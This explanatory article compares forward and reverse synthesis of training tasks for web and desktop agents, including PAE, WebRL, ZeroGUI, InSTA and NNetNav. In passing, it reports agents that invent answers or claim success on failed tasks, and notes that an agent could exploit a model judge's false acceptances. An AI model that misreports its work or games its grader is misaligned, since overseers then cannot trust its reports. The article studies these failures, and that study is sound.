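# Forward versus reverse task synthesis for training computer-use agents

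## Two orders for synthesizing training tasks

A computer-use agent is a model that operates software through its interface, by clicking, typing and scrolling, to carry out an instruction such as "put a blue teapot in my basket". Training one takes many tasks on many websites, phones and desktop programs, and people write too few of them. Researchers therefore have language models write tasks, in one of two orders. In forward synthesis, a model writes the instruction first and an agent then attempts it, so the model has to guess what the software can do. In reverse synthesis, an agent first uses the software without a definite task and a model then writes an instruction from what happened, which means guessing what goal a series of clicks would have served. Papers also call the forward order "instruction-first" or "task-driven", and the reverse order "interaction-first", "interaction-driven"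 or "retroactive".

### What the agent sees and does

At each step, the agent receives an observation and returns one action. The observation is a screenshot, a text outline of the screen called an accessibility tree, or both. In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a web agent on screenshots in which every link, button and text box is numbered. The agent picks a number and an action such as click, type or scroll. It can also wait, go back, jump to Google or submit an answer. An attempt ends when the agent submits an answer or has taken ten steps. Desktop agents need more actions, such as drags, double clicks and key combinations, and they often have to give the exact screen coordinates of a click.

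A trajectory τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T) is the recorded sequence of screens and actions in one attempt, where each o is an observation and each a is an action. A trajectory can teach an agent to follow instructions only if it is paired with an instruction g that it fulfils.

The obvious way to get such pairs is to record people. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had more than 600 part-time annotators record 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu over six months. The dataset cost about $32,000, or roughly $1.40 a task, including the reasoning text that a model added to each step. At that price, the main obstacle is coverage. In *NNetNav* (2024), Murty, Zhu and colleagues note that one flight-booking site wants an airport code typed in while another wants a choice from a menu, and an agent cannot know which in advance. Nobody could record a demonstration for every use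 of every site. Wang and colleagues say human labor limits their own dataset. *CUA-Suite* (2026) adds about 10,000 expert tasks in 87 desktop applications, but Nayak, Lin and colleagues still describe a shortage of human demonstration videos as the bottleneck.

Tasks take even more work to produce when they come with an executable check, a program that inspects the software and returns success or failure. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours in total producing 369 such tasks for *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), or nearly five hours per task.

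### The two procedures

Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Go-Browse*, set the two orders side by side as pseudocode. Slightly simplified, forward synthesis runs as follows.

1. Sample a goal from a proposer, a model that has some context c about the software: g ∼ P(g | c).
2. Put the software in its starting state s₀ and sample a trajectory from the agent, given the goal: τ ∼ A(τ | s₀, g).
3. Show both to a judge R, a model that decides whether the trajectory fulfils the goal. Keep the pair (g, τ) if R(g, τ) = 1.

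The context can be thin. For well-known sites such as Amazon, Zhou and colleagues found the site's name sufficient.

Reverse synthesis runs the other way.

1. Give an exploring agent only a general instruction e, for example to act as a certain kind of visitor, and sample a trajectory: τ ∼ A(τ | s₀, e).
2. Show the trajectory to a labeler, a model that writes an instruction for it: g ∼ L(g | τ).
3. Keep the pair (g, τ).

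Some reverse pipelines put a judge after the labeler as well.

In theory, the two orders are two ways of factoring the same distribution over goals g and trajectories τ, since p(g, τ) = p(g) p(τ | g) = p(τ) p(g | τ). If every model involved sampled from the exact distribution, both would yield the same pairs and the choice would be a matter of convenience. In practice, a proposer's goals are not a sample of what users ask, an agent given a goal often fails to reach it, and an exploring agent does not move through a site as a person with a purpose would. The orders differ in where these errors enter. Forward synthesis fixes the goal first, so the trajectory may not achieve it, while in reverse synthesis the trajectory comes first and the goal written for it may not fit.

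*SynWeaver* (2026) falls between the two orders. It has a model write the instruction from a "partial context", either a single page or the start of an exploration, and then samples a new trajectory for that instruction.

### One web shop in both orders

Suppose an online shop sells teapots and cups. Its home page has a search box, two categories, a basket and a help link. Customers check out as guests, so the shop has no accounts or order history.

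In the forward order, the proposer looks at the home page and writes two tasks. The first is "Put the cheapest teapot in the basket." The agent opens the category, sorts by price and adds the first item, and the judge checks the basket and accepts. The second is "Change the delivery address on my last order." Many shops allow this, but this one does not. The agent searches the help pages, finds a contact form, types an address into it and stops. If the judge rejects the pair, the only loss is a wasted attempt. If the judge accepts it because the form contains an address, the pair carries a false success label, meaning that the data marks it as a success although the trajectory does not fulfil the instruction.

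In the reverse order, the agent explores first, and a labeler then writes an instruction to match what it did. Suppose the agent opens a shop's teapot listings, sorts them by price, adds the cheapest to the basket, goes to the checkout, enters a postcode, sees a delivery charge and runs out of steps. Every click worked, so some instruction must fit, such as "Find out what delivery of the cheapest teapot to this postcode costs." But suppose the labeler writes "Buy the cheapest teapot." This instruction doesn't match because the agent never placed an order, and an agent trained on the pair learns to stop at the delivery page and report a purchase.

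The impossible request about an old order is unlikely to come up in this second run, because the exploring agent never sees a page that suggests it. But the labeler's safest option is a literal list of the clicks, which no customer would ask for. The more the label sounds like a real errand, the more the labeler has to assume an intention that the trajectory may not support.

### Plausible, feasible and grounded tasks

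Murty and colleagues distinguish plausible tasks from feasible ones. A plausible task fits the kind of site or app, whether or not it can be done there. A feasible task can be completed in the given software from the given starting state. In their example, deleting the first post in a Reddit forum is plausible but infeasible for a user who neither wrote the post nor moderates the forum.

They call the instructions from their own reverse method feasible by definition, because a person or agent has already done what each instruction describes. That holds only if the label is accurate. A feasible instruction can also be paired with a trajectory that doesn't carry it out. For example, "Buy the cheapest teapot" is feasible in the invented shop, but the pair is wrong because this trajectory did not buy the cheapest teapot.

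A grounded task is one that a model writes after seeing the actual contents of the software. A model that had seen only the landing page of a code-hosting site could not ask about Eric Bailey's contributions to a particular project, another example from *NNetNav*, because it would not have come across his name. Grounding makes a task more likely to be feasible but doesn't guarantee it, since the current user may not have permission to use a visible delete button. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) uses "grounded" differently, for any task defined before execution, which would include a task written from a site's name alone.

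Infeasible tasks can also be useful for training. *OSWorld* (Xie et al.) includes 30 deliberately impossible tasks among its 369. They come from real users who asked about discontinued or imaginary features, and the correct response is to declare failure. Training data made only of completed tasks gives an agent no practice at this. Forward synthesis produces infeasible requests unintentionally, and they could provide that practice if the judge recognized them as infeasible.

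### Two things called "reverse"

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, defines reverse synthesis as exploring an environment and then writing instructions from observations or trajectories. This definition covers two procedures with rather different properties.

One version, described above, keeps the explored trajectory in the data and labels it, as *NNetNav* does. The other keeps only the derived goal, discards the exploration and has an agent attempt the goal afresh. *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that put "reverse task synthesis" in its title, works this way. It records single actions with the screens before and after. A model describes each action, for instance as clicking a dropdown to show its options, and then proposes a larger goal that the action might serve, such as configuring the application's settings. OpenAI's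 GPT-4o then attempts that goal, and another model scores the result.

Once the goal exists, this is forward synthesis with a better-informed proposer. Feasibility is no longer guaranteed, because opening a dropdown does not prove that the configuration can be finished. In the teapot shop, a proposer that saw a voucher field could write "Apply a 10% voucher" when no valid voucher exists. The advantage is that the new trajectory aims at its goal from the first step, whereas an exploring agent wanders. According to *OpenMobile* (2026), when either procedure works from one exploration at a time, its instructions can be no more varied than what that trajectory revealed.

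Keeping the attempt and changing the goal is an older idea from robotics. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a hockey player whose puck misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the learner can store it as a successful attempt at that other target. In a toy problem of flipping n bits to match a pattern, the paper's standard algorithm handled up to 13 bits, and with hindsight replay it handled 50. The method assumes an exact mapping from any state to a goal that the state satisfies. For a puck, the mapping is its position. No such formula exists for a web page, so the labeler has to supply the goal, and it can be wrong. Hindsight replay also relies on off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose, whereas plain imitation copies those actions,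 including any detours.

### From pairs to a trained agent

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the actions in selected trajectories. It splits each pair into one example per step and adjusts the model π to make the recorded action more probable, by minimizing −∑ log π(aₜ | g, oₜ, earlier steps). The roughly 10,000 demonstrations in *NNetNav* become about 100,000 examples. The formula has no term for success, so training gives a pair wrongly labeled as successful the same weight as a correctly labeled one.

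Filtered imitation applies the same process to the agent's own attempts. The agent tries many tasks, a judge marks the results, and the agent imitates only the successes before trying again. Zhou and colleagues use it as the simplest form of reinforcement learning. Other forms also make the actions in failed attempts less likely. Every form needs a supply of goals and a reward for each new attempt. Developers want to maximize the true reward on the tasks that real users will bring, but they know neither that reward nor those tasks during training. They therefore use tasks from the proposer and rewards from the judge as substitutes.

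Reverse synthesis produces a goal and one trajectory that supposedly reaches it, which is enough for supervised fine-tuning. But if the agent tries to reach the same goal by a different route, that trajectory cannot be used to determine whether the attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning needs a judge or an executable check, whether the goals come from forward or reverse synthesis.

Four benchmarks supply most of the scores by which researchers compare these methods.

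- *WebArena*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), has 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and GitLab, and scores them by comparing answers or inspecting pages and databases.
- *WebVoyager*, by He, Yao and colleagues (2024), has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, with people or the model GPT-4V as judge; the two agreed in 85.3% of cases.
- *AndroidWorld*, by Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, fills in new names, dates and texts on each run, and reads success from the state of the device.
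- *OSWorld* has its 369 tasks in real desktop software, each with a prepared starting state and a checking script.

Scores from 2024 and 2025 are useful for comparing methods, but they don't show how well current agents perform. The best agent in the original *WebArena* test completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. Lù and Reddy report that the leading multi-agent systems had passed 70% by 2026. Comparisons also work best within a single paper, because papers use different test setups. Lù and Reddy test on 381 of the *WebArena* tasks, and *Surfer 2* (2025) has five GPT-4.1 judges vote on answers, while the original setup used one GPT-4 model.

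The order of synthesis may also separately affect several things that benchmark scores combine. Goals may differ in how closely they resemble what people ask of their software. The rate of false success labels may differ too, since it depends on the judge in forward synthesis and on the labeler in reverse synthesis. Benchmark scores also don't isolate whether either order can supply a reward signal reliable enough for an agent to keep learning from its own attempts.

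## Forward synthesis in Proposer-Agent-Evaluator

Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), a 2024 system by Zhou and colleagues, is a nearly minimal form of forward synthesis that trains the agent by filtered imitation. Models, rather than people, write the training tasks and check the results, so progress depends on how well models can predict what users want and judge whether the agent has done it.

### The training loop

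In PAE's notation, C is the hidden distribution of real users' tasks and R is the hidden reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. During training, PAE replaces C with a proposer Ĉ(z), which is given some context z about the site, and replaces R with a judge R̂. At test time, benchmarks with human-written tasks replace both C and R.

In the main experiments, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet is both proposer and judge. As proposer, it receives a website's name and one example task, about the price and specifications of a Mac Studio on Apple's site, and writes 25 more tasks for the named site. Under the prompt's instructions, the tasks must be varied and resemble requests that a likely user would make. Each should take three to seven steps, work without signing in, and not depend on the user's location or the current time. The agent's answer and last three screenshots must also be enough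 to tell whether it succeeded, which makes the tasks suitable for the judge. These rules exclude much of what people do online, such as changing an order, which usually requires an account.

The alternative context adds screenshots from what the paper calls user demonstrations. The researchers made the demonstrations themselves by trying ten typical tasks on each site and saving the ten most distinctive pages.

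Claude judges each attempt from the task, the agent's final answer and the last three screenshots, and returns 0 or 1. Proposer-Agent-Evaluator warns Claude in the prompt that the agent may well have made up the answer, and instructs it to reject any claim the screenshots don't support.

The agent is LLaVa-1.6, an open model that reads images and text, with 7 or 34 billion parameters. It writes a short thought before each action. The original 7B model completes no tasks, so it would never earn a reward to learn from. Zhou and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on 11,220 attempts by Claude 3 Sonnet on 85 other websites. For WebArena they added 3,000 attempts from each of the three test sites. The judge accepted only about a quarter of Claude's attempts, but the fine-tuning used all of them.

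The loop then has four steps.

1. Draw a task c from the proposer's pool, which held 100,000 tasks for the WebVoyager sites and 30,000 for WebArena.
2. Let the agent attempt it, and have the judge return R̂(τ, c).
3. After 4,096 attempts (2,048 on WebArena), adjust the agent to minimize −∑ R̂(τ, c) ∑ log π(aₜ | oₜ, c), where aₜ includes the thought as well as the action.
4. Repeat with the updated agent, leaving the proposer and judge unchanged.

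A rejected attempt has a weight of zero in this sum, while a wrongly accepted one has full weight.

### Results on two benchmarks

On WebVoyager, the 7B agent's score rose from 14.9% after the warm-up to 22.3%, and the 34B agent's rose from 22.2% to 33.0%. Qwen2VL-72B, the best open model until then, scored 22.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.5%. The test covered 557 tasks on 13 of the 15 sites, because changes to the other two had made their tasks impossible.

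Zhou and colleagues also tested the agents on 500 model-written tasks on 85 "unseen" websites, and the 7B agent improved from 9.1% to 16.3%. The loop had not used these websites, but the warm-up attempts came from the same 85.

Claude 3 Sonnet graded the WebVoyager results and also assigned the rewards during training, so an agent could raise its score by learning what Claude wrongly accepts. However, an agent trained with the small open model Qwen2VL-7B as proposer and judge still reached 21.7% when Claude graded the test, which is evidence against this being the main explanation for the scores.

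Human raters also checked 200 trajectories per method. On average, the judge's success rates were within 1.7 percentage points of theirs, but it disagreed with them on 8.6% of individual trajectories. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were therefore probably about equally common, each around 4% of all attempts. For an agent with a 22% success rate, this would mean that roughly a fifth of the accepted attempts were actually failures.

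WebArena scores its tasks with real checks, but most of its tasks were too hard for this agent. After the warm-up, it scored 1.4% on the forum and 5.8% on the shop, and about half of those successes were false because the agent had guessed "no" or "N/A" on tasks that happened to be impossible. This left almost nothing to imitate, so the researchers built an easier version with 50 rewritten tasks each for the forum and the shop, and the 108 original tasks for the map site.

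On this easier version of WebArena, the 7B agent improved from 18.0% to 24.6%. The paper's text gives the gain as 10.8 points, but its results table shows 6.6. More than half of the gain came from the shop, which rose from 25.4% to 42.3%, while the forum and the map each gained 4.3 points. The rewritten tests are as simple as opening the "Patio and Garden" category. The proposer's prompt for the shop and the forum also asked for very basic tasks and told it that they need not be what real users would do. The shop result therefore shows that an agent can learn a site's basic functions from synthetic tasks, but it is little evidence about realistic tasks. The map is a better test of realistic tasks, although its proposer had three hand-written map tasks as examples.

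Showing the proposer screenshots from demonstrations made little difference to the agent's final score. The agent reached 25.7% with the screenshots and 24.6% when the proposer knew only the site's name, a gap of about two tasks out of 208. The screenshots did change which tasks the proposer wrote. Given only the name OpenStreetMap, it wrote a task to find the nearest cinema and its current showtimes, which the site does not list. On that site, the agent completed far fewer of its training tasks when the proposer had only the name, but it scored almost as well on the test (19.5% against 21.7%). This would be expected if the judge discards most attempts at impossible tasks.

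Success on proposed tasks can also overstate an agent's ability on human-written ones. An agent trained without the written thoughts still improved on the proposed tasks, but it did much worse than the full system on the human-written tasks. The thoughts may help because they link each action to a reason that also applies to new requests.

### Are models better at proposing and judging than at acting?

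Zhou and colleagues explain the gains by an asymmetry. A model knows that shoppers put products in baskets, and it can recognize a product in a basket on a screenshot, even if it could not have found the product and put it there. To test this, they replaced Claude with weaker models as proposer and judge, with these results on the eased WebArena:

| Proposer and judge | Its own score as an agent | LLaVa-7B after training |
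|---|---|---|
| None (warm-up only) | – | 18.0% |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 7.5% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2VL-72B | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.0% | 24.6% |

Training with Qwen2VL-7B improved the agent by 5.1 points, even though Qwen2VL-7B was a much worse agent than the one being trained. So the loop does more than copy a stronger model. Training with Qwen2VL-72B also produced an agent that outperformed Qwen2VL-72B.

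But these runs don't show that the asymmetry holds for each role separately, because the researchers replaced the proposer and the judge together. Qwen2VL's scores as an agent may also understate its comprehension, since most of its failures were low-level, such as failing to identify which button to click. Every run also started from the warm-up on Claude's attempts, so none was independent of a stronger model.

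Proposer-Agent-Evaluator lists as a limitation that open models are too unreliable to serve as judges, which seems to conflict with the 23.1%. Both could be true, because even an unreliable judge can raise the share of successes in the training data. Suppose the agent completes a share p of its tasks, and the judge accepts a share r of the successes and f of the failures. The share of real successes among the accepted attempts is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f), which exceeds p whenever r exceeds f. With p = 20%, a poor judge that accepts 70% of successes and 20% of failures produces a training set that is 47% real successes. Over half of the set is mislabeled, but its success rate is still more than double the agent's.

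It is also better than the warm-up data, three quarters of which the judge had rejected, so part of the gain in every row may come from no longer imitating so many failures. Fine-tuning on only the accepted quarter of Claude's attempts would show how large that part is. The 7B agent's errors on WebVoyager fit this explanation. After the warm-up, 37% of its failures were hallucinations, such as quoting an iPhone's trade-in value without opening the page that lists it. PAE reduced this share to 23%.

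### What the judge should look at

The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of model. Zhou and colleagues compared the outcome judge with two alternatives, all three built on Claude 3 Sonnet.

One judge marked every step according to whether it brought the agent closer to the goal, and the agent imitated every approved step. This judge approved too many steps, and the agent ended up below its starting score. Judging a single step is harder than judging an outcome because a click can look sensible without bringing the agent closer to the goal.

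The other method had Claude write a checking function for each task, after seeing three examples from WebArena. These functions often required the agent to reach a web address that Claude had invented, so most of the tasks became impossible to learn. Running each function against the real site would have exposed many of these errors. The resulting agent did worse than the one trained with the outcome judge, but only the step judge made the agent worse than it was before training. This fits the loss function, which ignores successes that the evaluator misses but gives full weight to failures that it marks as successes.

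### New tasks from failures in WebRL

PAE's proposer receives no feedback on which tasks are hard for the agent. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead generates tasks from the agent's failures. In each of eight phases, GPT-4o receives instructions that the agent failed to carry out and writes new ones of similar difficulty. GPT-4o is prompted to reuse the place names, usernames and products in those instructions, so the new tasks are less likely to require something the site doesn't contain.

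New tasks then pass through two filters. The first keeps only tasks that a critic network scores between 0.05 and 0.75. The critic is trained to predict, from the starting page, whether the current agent will succeed. GPT-4o then removes infeasible tasks, using rules the researchers derived by reviewing generated tasks by hand. Each training phase uses 500 of the remaining tasks.

Qi and colleagues also trained their own judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads the instruction, the list of actions and the code of the final page. They trained it on 12,200 attempts labeled by real checks. It agreed with the WebArena checks in 80.8% of cases, compared with 71% to 73% for three judges based on GPT-4. It was 79.4% accurate on 100 attempts labeled by people.

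The update also uses failed attempts. For each action it estimates an advantage A, meaning how much better the attempt went than the critic predicted, and minimizes (β log(π/π_ref) − A)², where π_ref is the agent from the previous phase. Actions become more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, while β limits how much the agent changes in one phase. A store of earlier successes keeps the agent from forgetting old skills.

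Llama-3.1-8B solved 4.8% of 165 WebArena tasks untrained, 20.6% after imitating human demonstrations, and 42.4% after *WebRL*. Filtered imitation, PAE's update rule, reached 23.0%, but that run used only first-phase data, so it does not show what PAE's repeated loop would have achieved. *WebRL* restricted to its first-phase tasks is a better comparison. It improved more slowly than full *WebRL* and leveled off at a lower score, so new tasks matched to the agent's ability helped.

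This method needs more human input than PAE does, because it began with 1,186 training examples with checks, on the same websites as the test. Its difficulty filter doesn't measure whether anyone would want the task done. For example, one generated instruction is to find the "Ship-to Name" on the completed orders with the lowest values between two dates.

### Stricter judging in ZeroGUI

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied forward synthesis to desktop and phone software. GPT-4o generates ten new desktop tasks at a time from a screenshot of a starting state and some example tasks. Some tasks are deliberately infeasible, and the agent has to declare failure on those. The researchers trained the agent on 725 of the more than 4,000 generated desktop tasks.

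Their judge, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives every screenshot but none of the agent's text. It judges each attempt four times, and the agent gets a reward only if all four verdicts are "success". To test this design, Yang and colleagues labeled a sample of attempts by hand and trained separate agents with different judges. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted. The last column gives the agent's success rate on *OSWorld* tasks in three everyday applications.

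| Judge's input | Precision | Recall | Agent after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's text | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, with voting | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The agent often reported success when it had failed, and the judge accepted the report. The judge that accepted the fewest false successes produced the best agent, even though it missed almost half of the real ones. Still, 38.5% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Many web tasks are questions, so PAE's judge has to consider the agent's answer. This may be why its prompt warns so strongly about invented answers.

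*ZeroGUI* also changes the update, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts each task 64 times, and each attempt gets the advantage (R̂ − mean) / standard deviation, with the mean and standard deviation taken over the 64 rewards. Attempts with below-average rewards become less likely. If all 64 attempts fail, the task has no effect on the update. On the same three applications, GRPO reached 27.2%, compared with 24.5% for repeatedly imitating the agent's accepted attempts, as PAE does.

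The gains on all of *OSWorld* were smaller. Training on generated tasks raised the 7B model UI-TARS from 17.7% to 18.2%, well within the variation between runs. It reached 20.2% only after a second stage of training on the test tasks themselves, using the judge's rewards instead of the real checks.

The first gain was small because the agent improved on feasible tasks but apparently got worse at refusing impossible ones. Its score on feasible tasks rose from 11.3% to 14.7%. Together with the overall scores, this implies that its correct refusals fell from about 27 of the 30 impossible tasks to about 17. Yang and colleagues suggest that false rewards made the agent overconfident, and that the judge lacks the knowledge of specific programs needed to recognize an impossible request. Training on the deliberately infeasible tasks limited the decline. In the three applications, leaving them out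 cut success on impossible requests from 41.3% to 22.1%.

PAE's simpler rule remains in use. *WebGym* (2026) trains Qwen3-VL-8B with an update equivalent to imitating only the successes, and raises its score on WebGym's own test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%. *OpenWebRL* (2026) uses GRPO on live websites but, like PAE, first trains its small models on a stronger model's trajectories.

### Proposals for 150,000 sites in InSTA

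*InSTA* (2025) applies the forward order to as many websites as possible. It takes the million most prominent sites in a public crawl of the web and gives each site's address to Llama 3.1 70B. The model rejects 85% of the sites as unsuitable or unsafe and writes one task for each of the remaining 150,000. Running the model on all million sites took 14 hours on 16 GPUs.

Experts judged 75% to 89% of the tasks that models proposed from only a website's address to be feasible, compared with 54% of the tasks written by people. The two did equally well on popular sites, but the models did better on obscure ones, which the human writers did not know. A low feasibility rate can therefore also occur when people write tasks for software they haven't used.

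Llama 3.1 70B then attempted every task and judged the results by estimating a probability of success. Its verdicts matched human labels in 81.7% of cases, and in 93.1% of the cases where it was fully confident, with a precision of 0.87. It was fully confident of success on 16.7% of the tasks. The researchers also required at least three actions and removed attempts that ran into server errors, blocked pages or CAPTCHAs. That left 7,463 demonstrations, about one for every 20 tasks proposed.

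This version of *InSTA* makes a single pass, so the agent never practices on the tasks it failed. The researchers mixed the demonstrations with human data and measured how often a trained agent chose the right element and action at each step. Adding the demonstrations to only 32 human-recorded actions from the Mind2Web dataset raised this accuracy by a relative 89.5%, but the gain fell to 12.1% with 256 human actions. Adding them to all the available human data made little difference on the standard tests.

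The gains over agents trained on two human datasets were much larger, at 149% and 156%, on 500 demonstrations from the pipeline that were held out of training. Those demonstrations cover a far wider range of sites than the standard tests. But they come from the same proposer, agent and judge as the training data, so part of the gain may reflect similar tasks and similar ways of solving them. In a later version of the work, an agent with 1.7 billion parameters reached a success rate of 56.9% and outperformed the 235-billion-parameter model that collected its training data.

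## Reverse synthesis in NNetNav

NNetNav keeps its explored trajectories, so its labeler has to assign a purpose to clicks that had no definite one. An agent freely exploring a real website also does little worth describing, and much of NNetNav's design is meant to address this problem.

### BAGEL's round trips

An earlier system by the same lead author met both problems on a small scale. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *BAGEL*, gave one language model, Google's PaLM 2, four jobs. It explores a page without an instruction, labels the trajectory with one, attempts instructions, and filters out pairs that don't match. When the filter rejects a pair, the model attempts the instruction from scratch, the labeler describes the new attempt, and the cycle repeats for up to five rounds. If p_k(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ after k rounds, then

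p_k(τ) = Σ p_{k−1}(τ′) · p_label(g | τ′) · p_agent(τ | g),

where the sum runs over all earlier trajectories τ′ and instructions g. Over the rounds, the process shifts towards trajectories that an instruction can describe and that the agent can produce when given that instruction.

BAGEL allows an early comparison of the two orders because its loop can also start from an instruction that the model guesses from the first screen. BAGEL tests both orders on the ten hardest of 55 tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small artificial web pages for jobs such as picking a date or booking a flight. It puts the demonstrations with the most similar instructions into the agent's prompt as examples, without fine-tuning. Without examples, the agent's mean reward was 46.8 out of 100.

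| Starting point | One pass | With round trips |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Trajectory | 53.0 | 61.0 |

In a single pass, whether the instruction or the trajectory came first made a difference of one point. The round trips made a larger difference. From the second round on, every trajectory is an attempt at an instruction, as in forward synthesis, so the 61.0 result comes from a mixture of the two orders.

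The model's own filter let through some demonstrations that did not achieve their instructions. When Murty and colleagues checked the demonstrations by hand and removed the incorrect ones, the score rose by another 7 points.

BAGEL had no good way to explore a large site. Its episodes ended after 15 actions, and they lacked variety even on the toy pages. Every flight-booking demonstration was for a flight in December, while the test used dates from the whole year. On a real site with 20 things to click on each page, 16 clicks can form about 6.5 × 10²⁰ sequences, and hardly any of them serve a purpose.

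### Cutting aimless episodes short

In NNetNav, the exploring agent receives a description of a kind of person and simulates a task this person might perform, in at most 40 actions on WebArena. It doesn't have to say what the task is. After each action, a model compares the page before and after and describes the change in a sentence or two. The labeler reads these descriptions and writes an instruction. A judge then reads the instruction and the same descriptions, and scores how well they match on a scale of 1 to 5.

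NNetNav labels the trajectory so far after every four actions, and cuts the episode if no meaningful sub-task fits. The reason is that complicated instructions usually contain simpler ones. "Find out what delivery of the cheapest teapot costs" contains "Find the cheapest teapot", so an agent carrying out the longer instruction will usually have done something early on that a simpler one describes. If an agent's first four actions were to open the help page, scroll, go back and open an empty basket, there is little reason to continue for another 36.

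Pruning makes the search practical because most of the search space consists of sequences that begin badly, and NNetNav abandons these without trying their continuations. On WebArena, it had pruned over 60% of episodes after 16 actions, avoiding up to 24 more actions in each. On MiniWoB++, it pruned 65% after four actions, in cases where those actions had failed to execute.

These figures don't measure the rule's drawbacks. A check after four actions may cut useful tasks that start slowly, such as one where the agent reads a returns policy before looking for the order. The rule also favors episodes made up of small finished jobs, and some of the resulting instructions read like lists of separate tasks. In one, the agent has to switch a forum profile to German and to Accra's time zone, and then view the search results for "r/art". Each part is feasible, but it is hard to imagine anyone asking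 for all of them at once.

### Turning exploration into a demonstration

As in PAE, each recorded action comes with written reasoning, but the exploring agent's reasoning is about the person it is simulating. A model trained on it would learn to justify its actions by something other than the user's request. Before training, Murty and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite the reasoning so that it leads from the inferred instruction to the recorded action.

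The episode also needs a new final action, because WebArena and WebVoyager require an explicit stop action, which must contain the answer if the instruction is a question. The exploring agent had no question to answer, so a model fills in the stop action from the instruction and the final page. If the question asks for a price that the agent saw three pages earlier, the final page may not show it, and the model then has to guess. In the released code, this step comes after the filtering, so the judge has not checked the answer. PAE's judge, by contrast, compares the answer with screenshots.

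The descriptions of page changes are another weak point. The labeler and the judge both depend on them, so if a description wrongly reports that an order went through, the labeler will write "Buy the teapot" and the judge will have no evidence that the label is wrong. The scoring is also lenient. The judge's prompt allows a 4 for minor errors or for a task more than 70% complete, so any cutoff below 5 admits some instructions that the trajectory doesn't fully carry out.

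### The controlled comparison

Murty and colleagues compared the two orders directly by using GPT-4o mini to generate data both ways. In the reverse order, the model explored for 50 episodes on each WebArena site and 80 on each of eight MiniWoB++ pages. In the forward order, it wrote the same numbers of instructions and then attempted them. The same judge filtered both datasets, and they matched the number of demonstrations before fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on each. In a third condition, they kept NNetNav's instructions but discarded its trajectories and had GPT-4o mini attempt the instructions from scratch.

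| Training data | MiniWoB++ (mean reward) | WebArena (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 1.0% |
| Forward | 0.28 | 4.2% |
| NNetNav | 0.48 | 7.2% |
| NNetNav's instructions, new trajectories | 0.36 | 6.0% |

By these figures, NNetNav beat forward synthesis by 0.20 on MiniWoB++ and 3.0 points on WebArena. The paper's text reports gains of 12 and 1.2 points over forward data, but those are the gaps between NNetNav and the third condition.

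The third condition uses the same instructions as NNetNav, which separates the value of the instructions from that of the trajectories. On WebArena, the remaining gap of 1.2 points comes from NNetNav's trajectories, which were collected before the instructions were written, and the other 1.8 points of the gain come from better instructions. On MiniWoB++, the trajectories account for a larger share of the gain, 0.12 out of 0.20.

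Trajectories collected before their tasks are written may be better because GPT-4o mini often fails when it has to reach a given goal. Gandhi and Neubig put its success rate on WebArena at 19%. When it explores, it only has to reach some outcome, and the labeler then writes a task to match. Reverse synthesis can therefore collect demonstrations of tasks that the same model would fail if asked to do them. Another possible explanation is a difference in filtering. The paper describes filtering for the forward data but not for the new trajectories in the third condition. If the researchers left those unfiltered, failed attempts among them would explain part of the gap.

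The forward side of the comparison was also weak, because its proposer saw only the site's landing page and a description of a person. A proposer that had explored the site first might have written instructions as good as NNetNav's. The third condition is close to that case, since it consists of forward attempts at instructions drawn from real exploration, and on WebArena it recovered more than half of NNetNav's advantage. The differences in the table therefore can't be attributed to order alone.

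The WebArena numbers are small as well. In a related experiment, the untrained agent solved 3.8% of the shop tasks, none on the other sites, and 1.0% overall. Those figures are consistent with one success among 26 shop tasks and roughly 100 tasks in all. If so, a gap of three points is about three tasks. The MiniWoB++ result comes from 160 runs and shows a larger difference, but MiniWoB++ pages are much simpler than real sites.

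A related experiment tested whether NNetNav needs a stronger model to generate its data. Llama-3.1-8B explored for 200 episodes per site, which produced 302 demonstrations, and fine-tuning the same model on them raised its score from 1.0% to 5.3%. All of the gain came from the shop and the map, and the model still completed no tasks on the forum, GitLab or the shop's administration pages.

### The full dataset and later tests

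For the main dataset, Murty and colleagues collected about 10,000 demonstrations from 15 live websites and the five WebArena sites. Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on them reached 16.3% on WebArena and 35.2% on WebVoyager, about 15 and 31 points higher than before fine-tuning. At the time, this was the best result for a method without human demonstrations, and slightly better than GPT-4 without fine-tuning. Gandhi and Neubig soon got a higher score by fine-tuning a model on their own data than by fine-tuning the same base model on NNetNav's.

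Adding data from the test sites to data from other sites improved the score on 3 of the 5 WebArena sites and 10 of the 13 live sites. This supports the case for exploring each site instead of relying on general knowledge of websites, although a forward system can also collect data from the test sites.

The trained agents handled buttons, forms and searches well, but they repeated actions and took redundant steps. They may have learned this from imitating wandering trajectories, but the cause remains uncertain without the same analysis of an agent trained on forward data.

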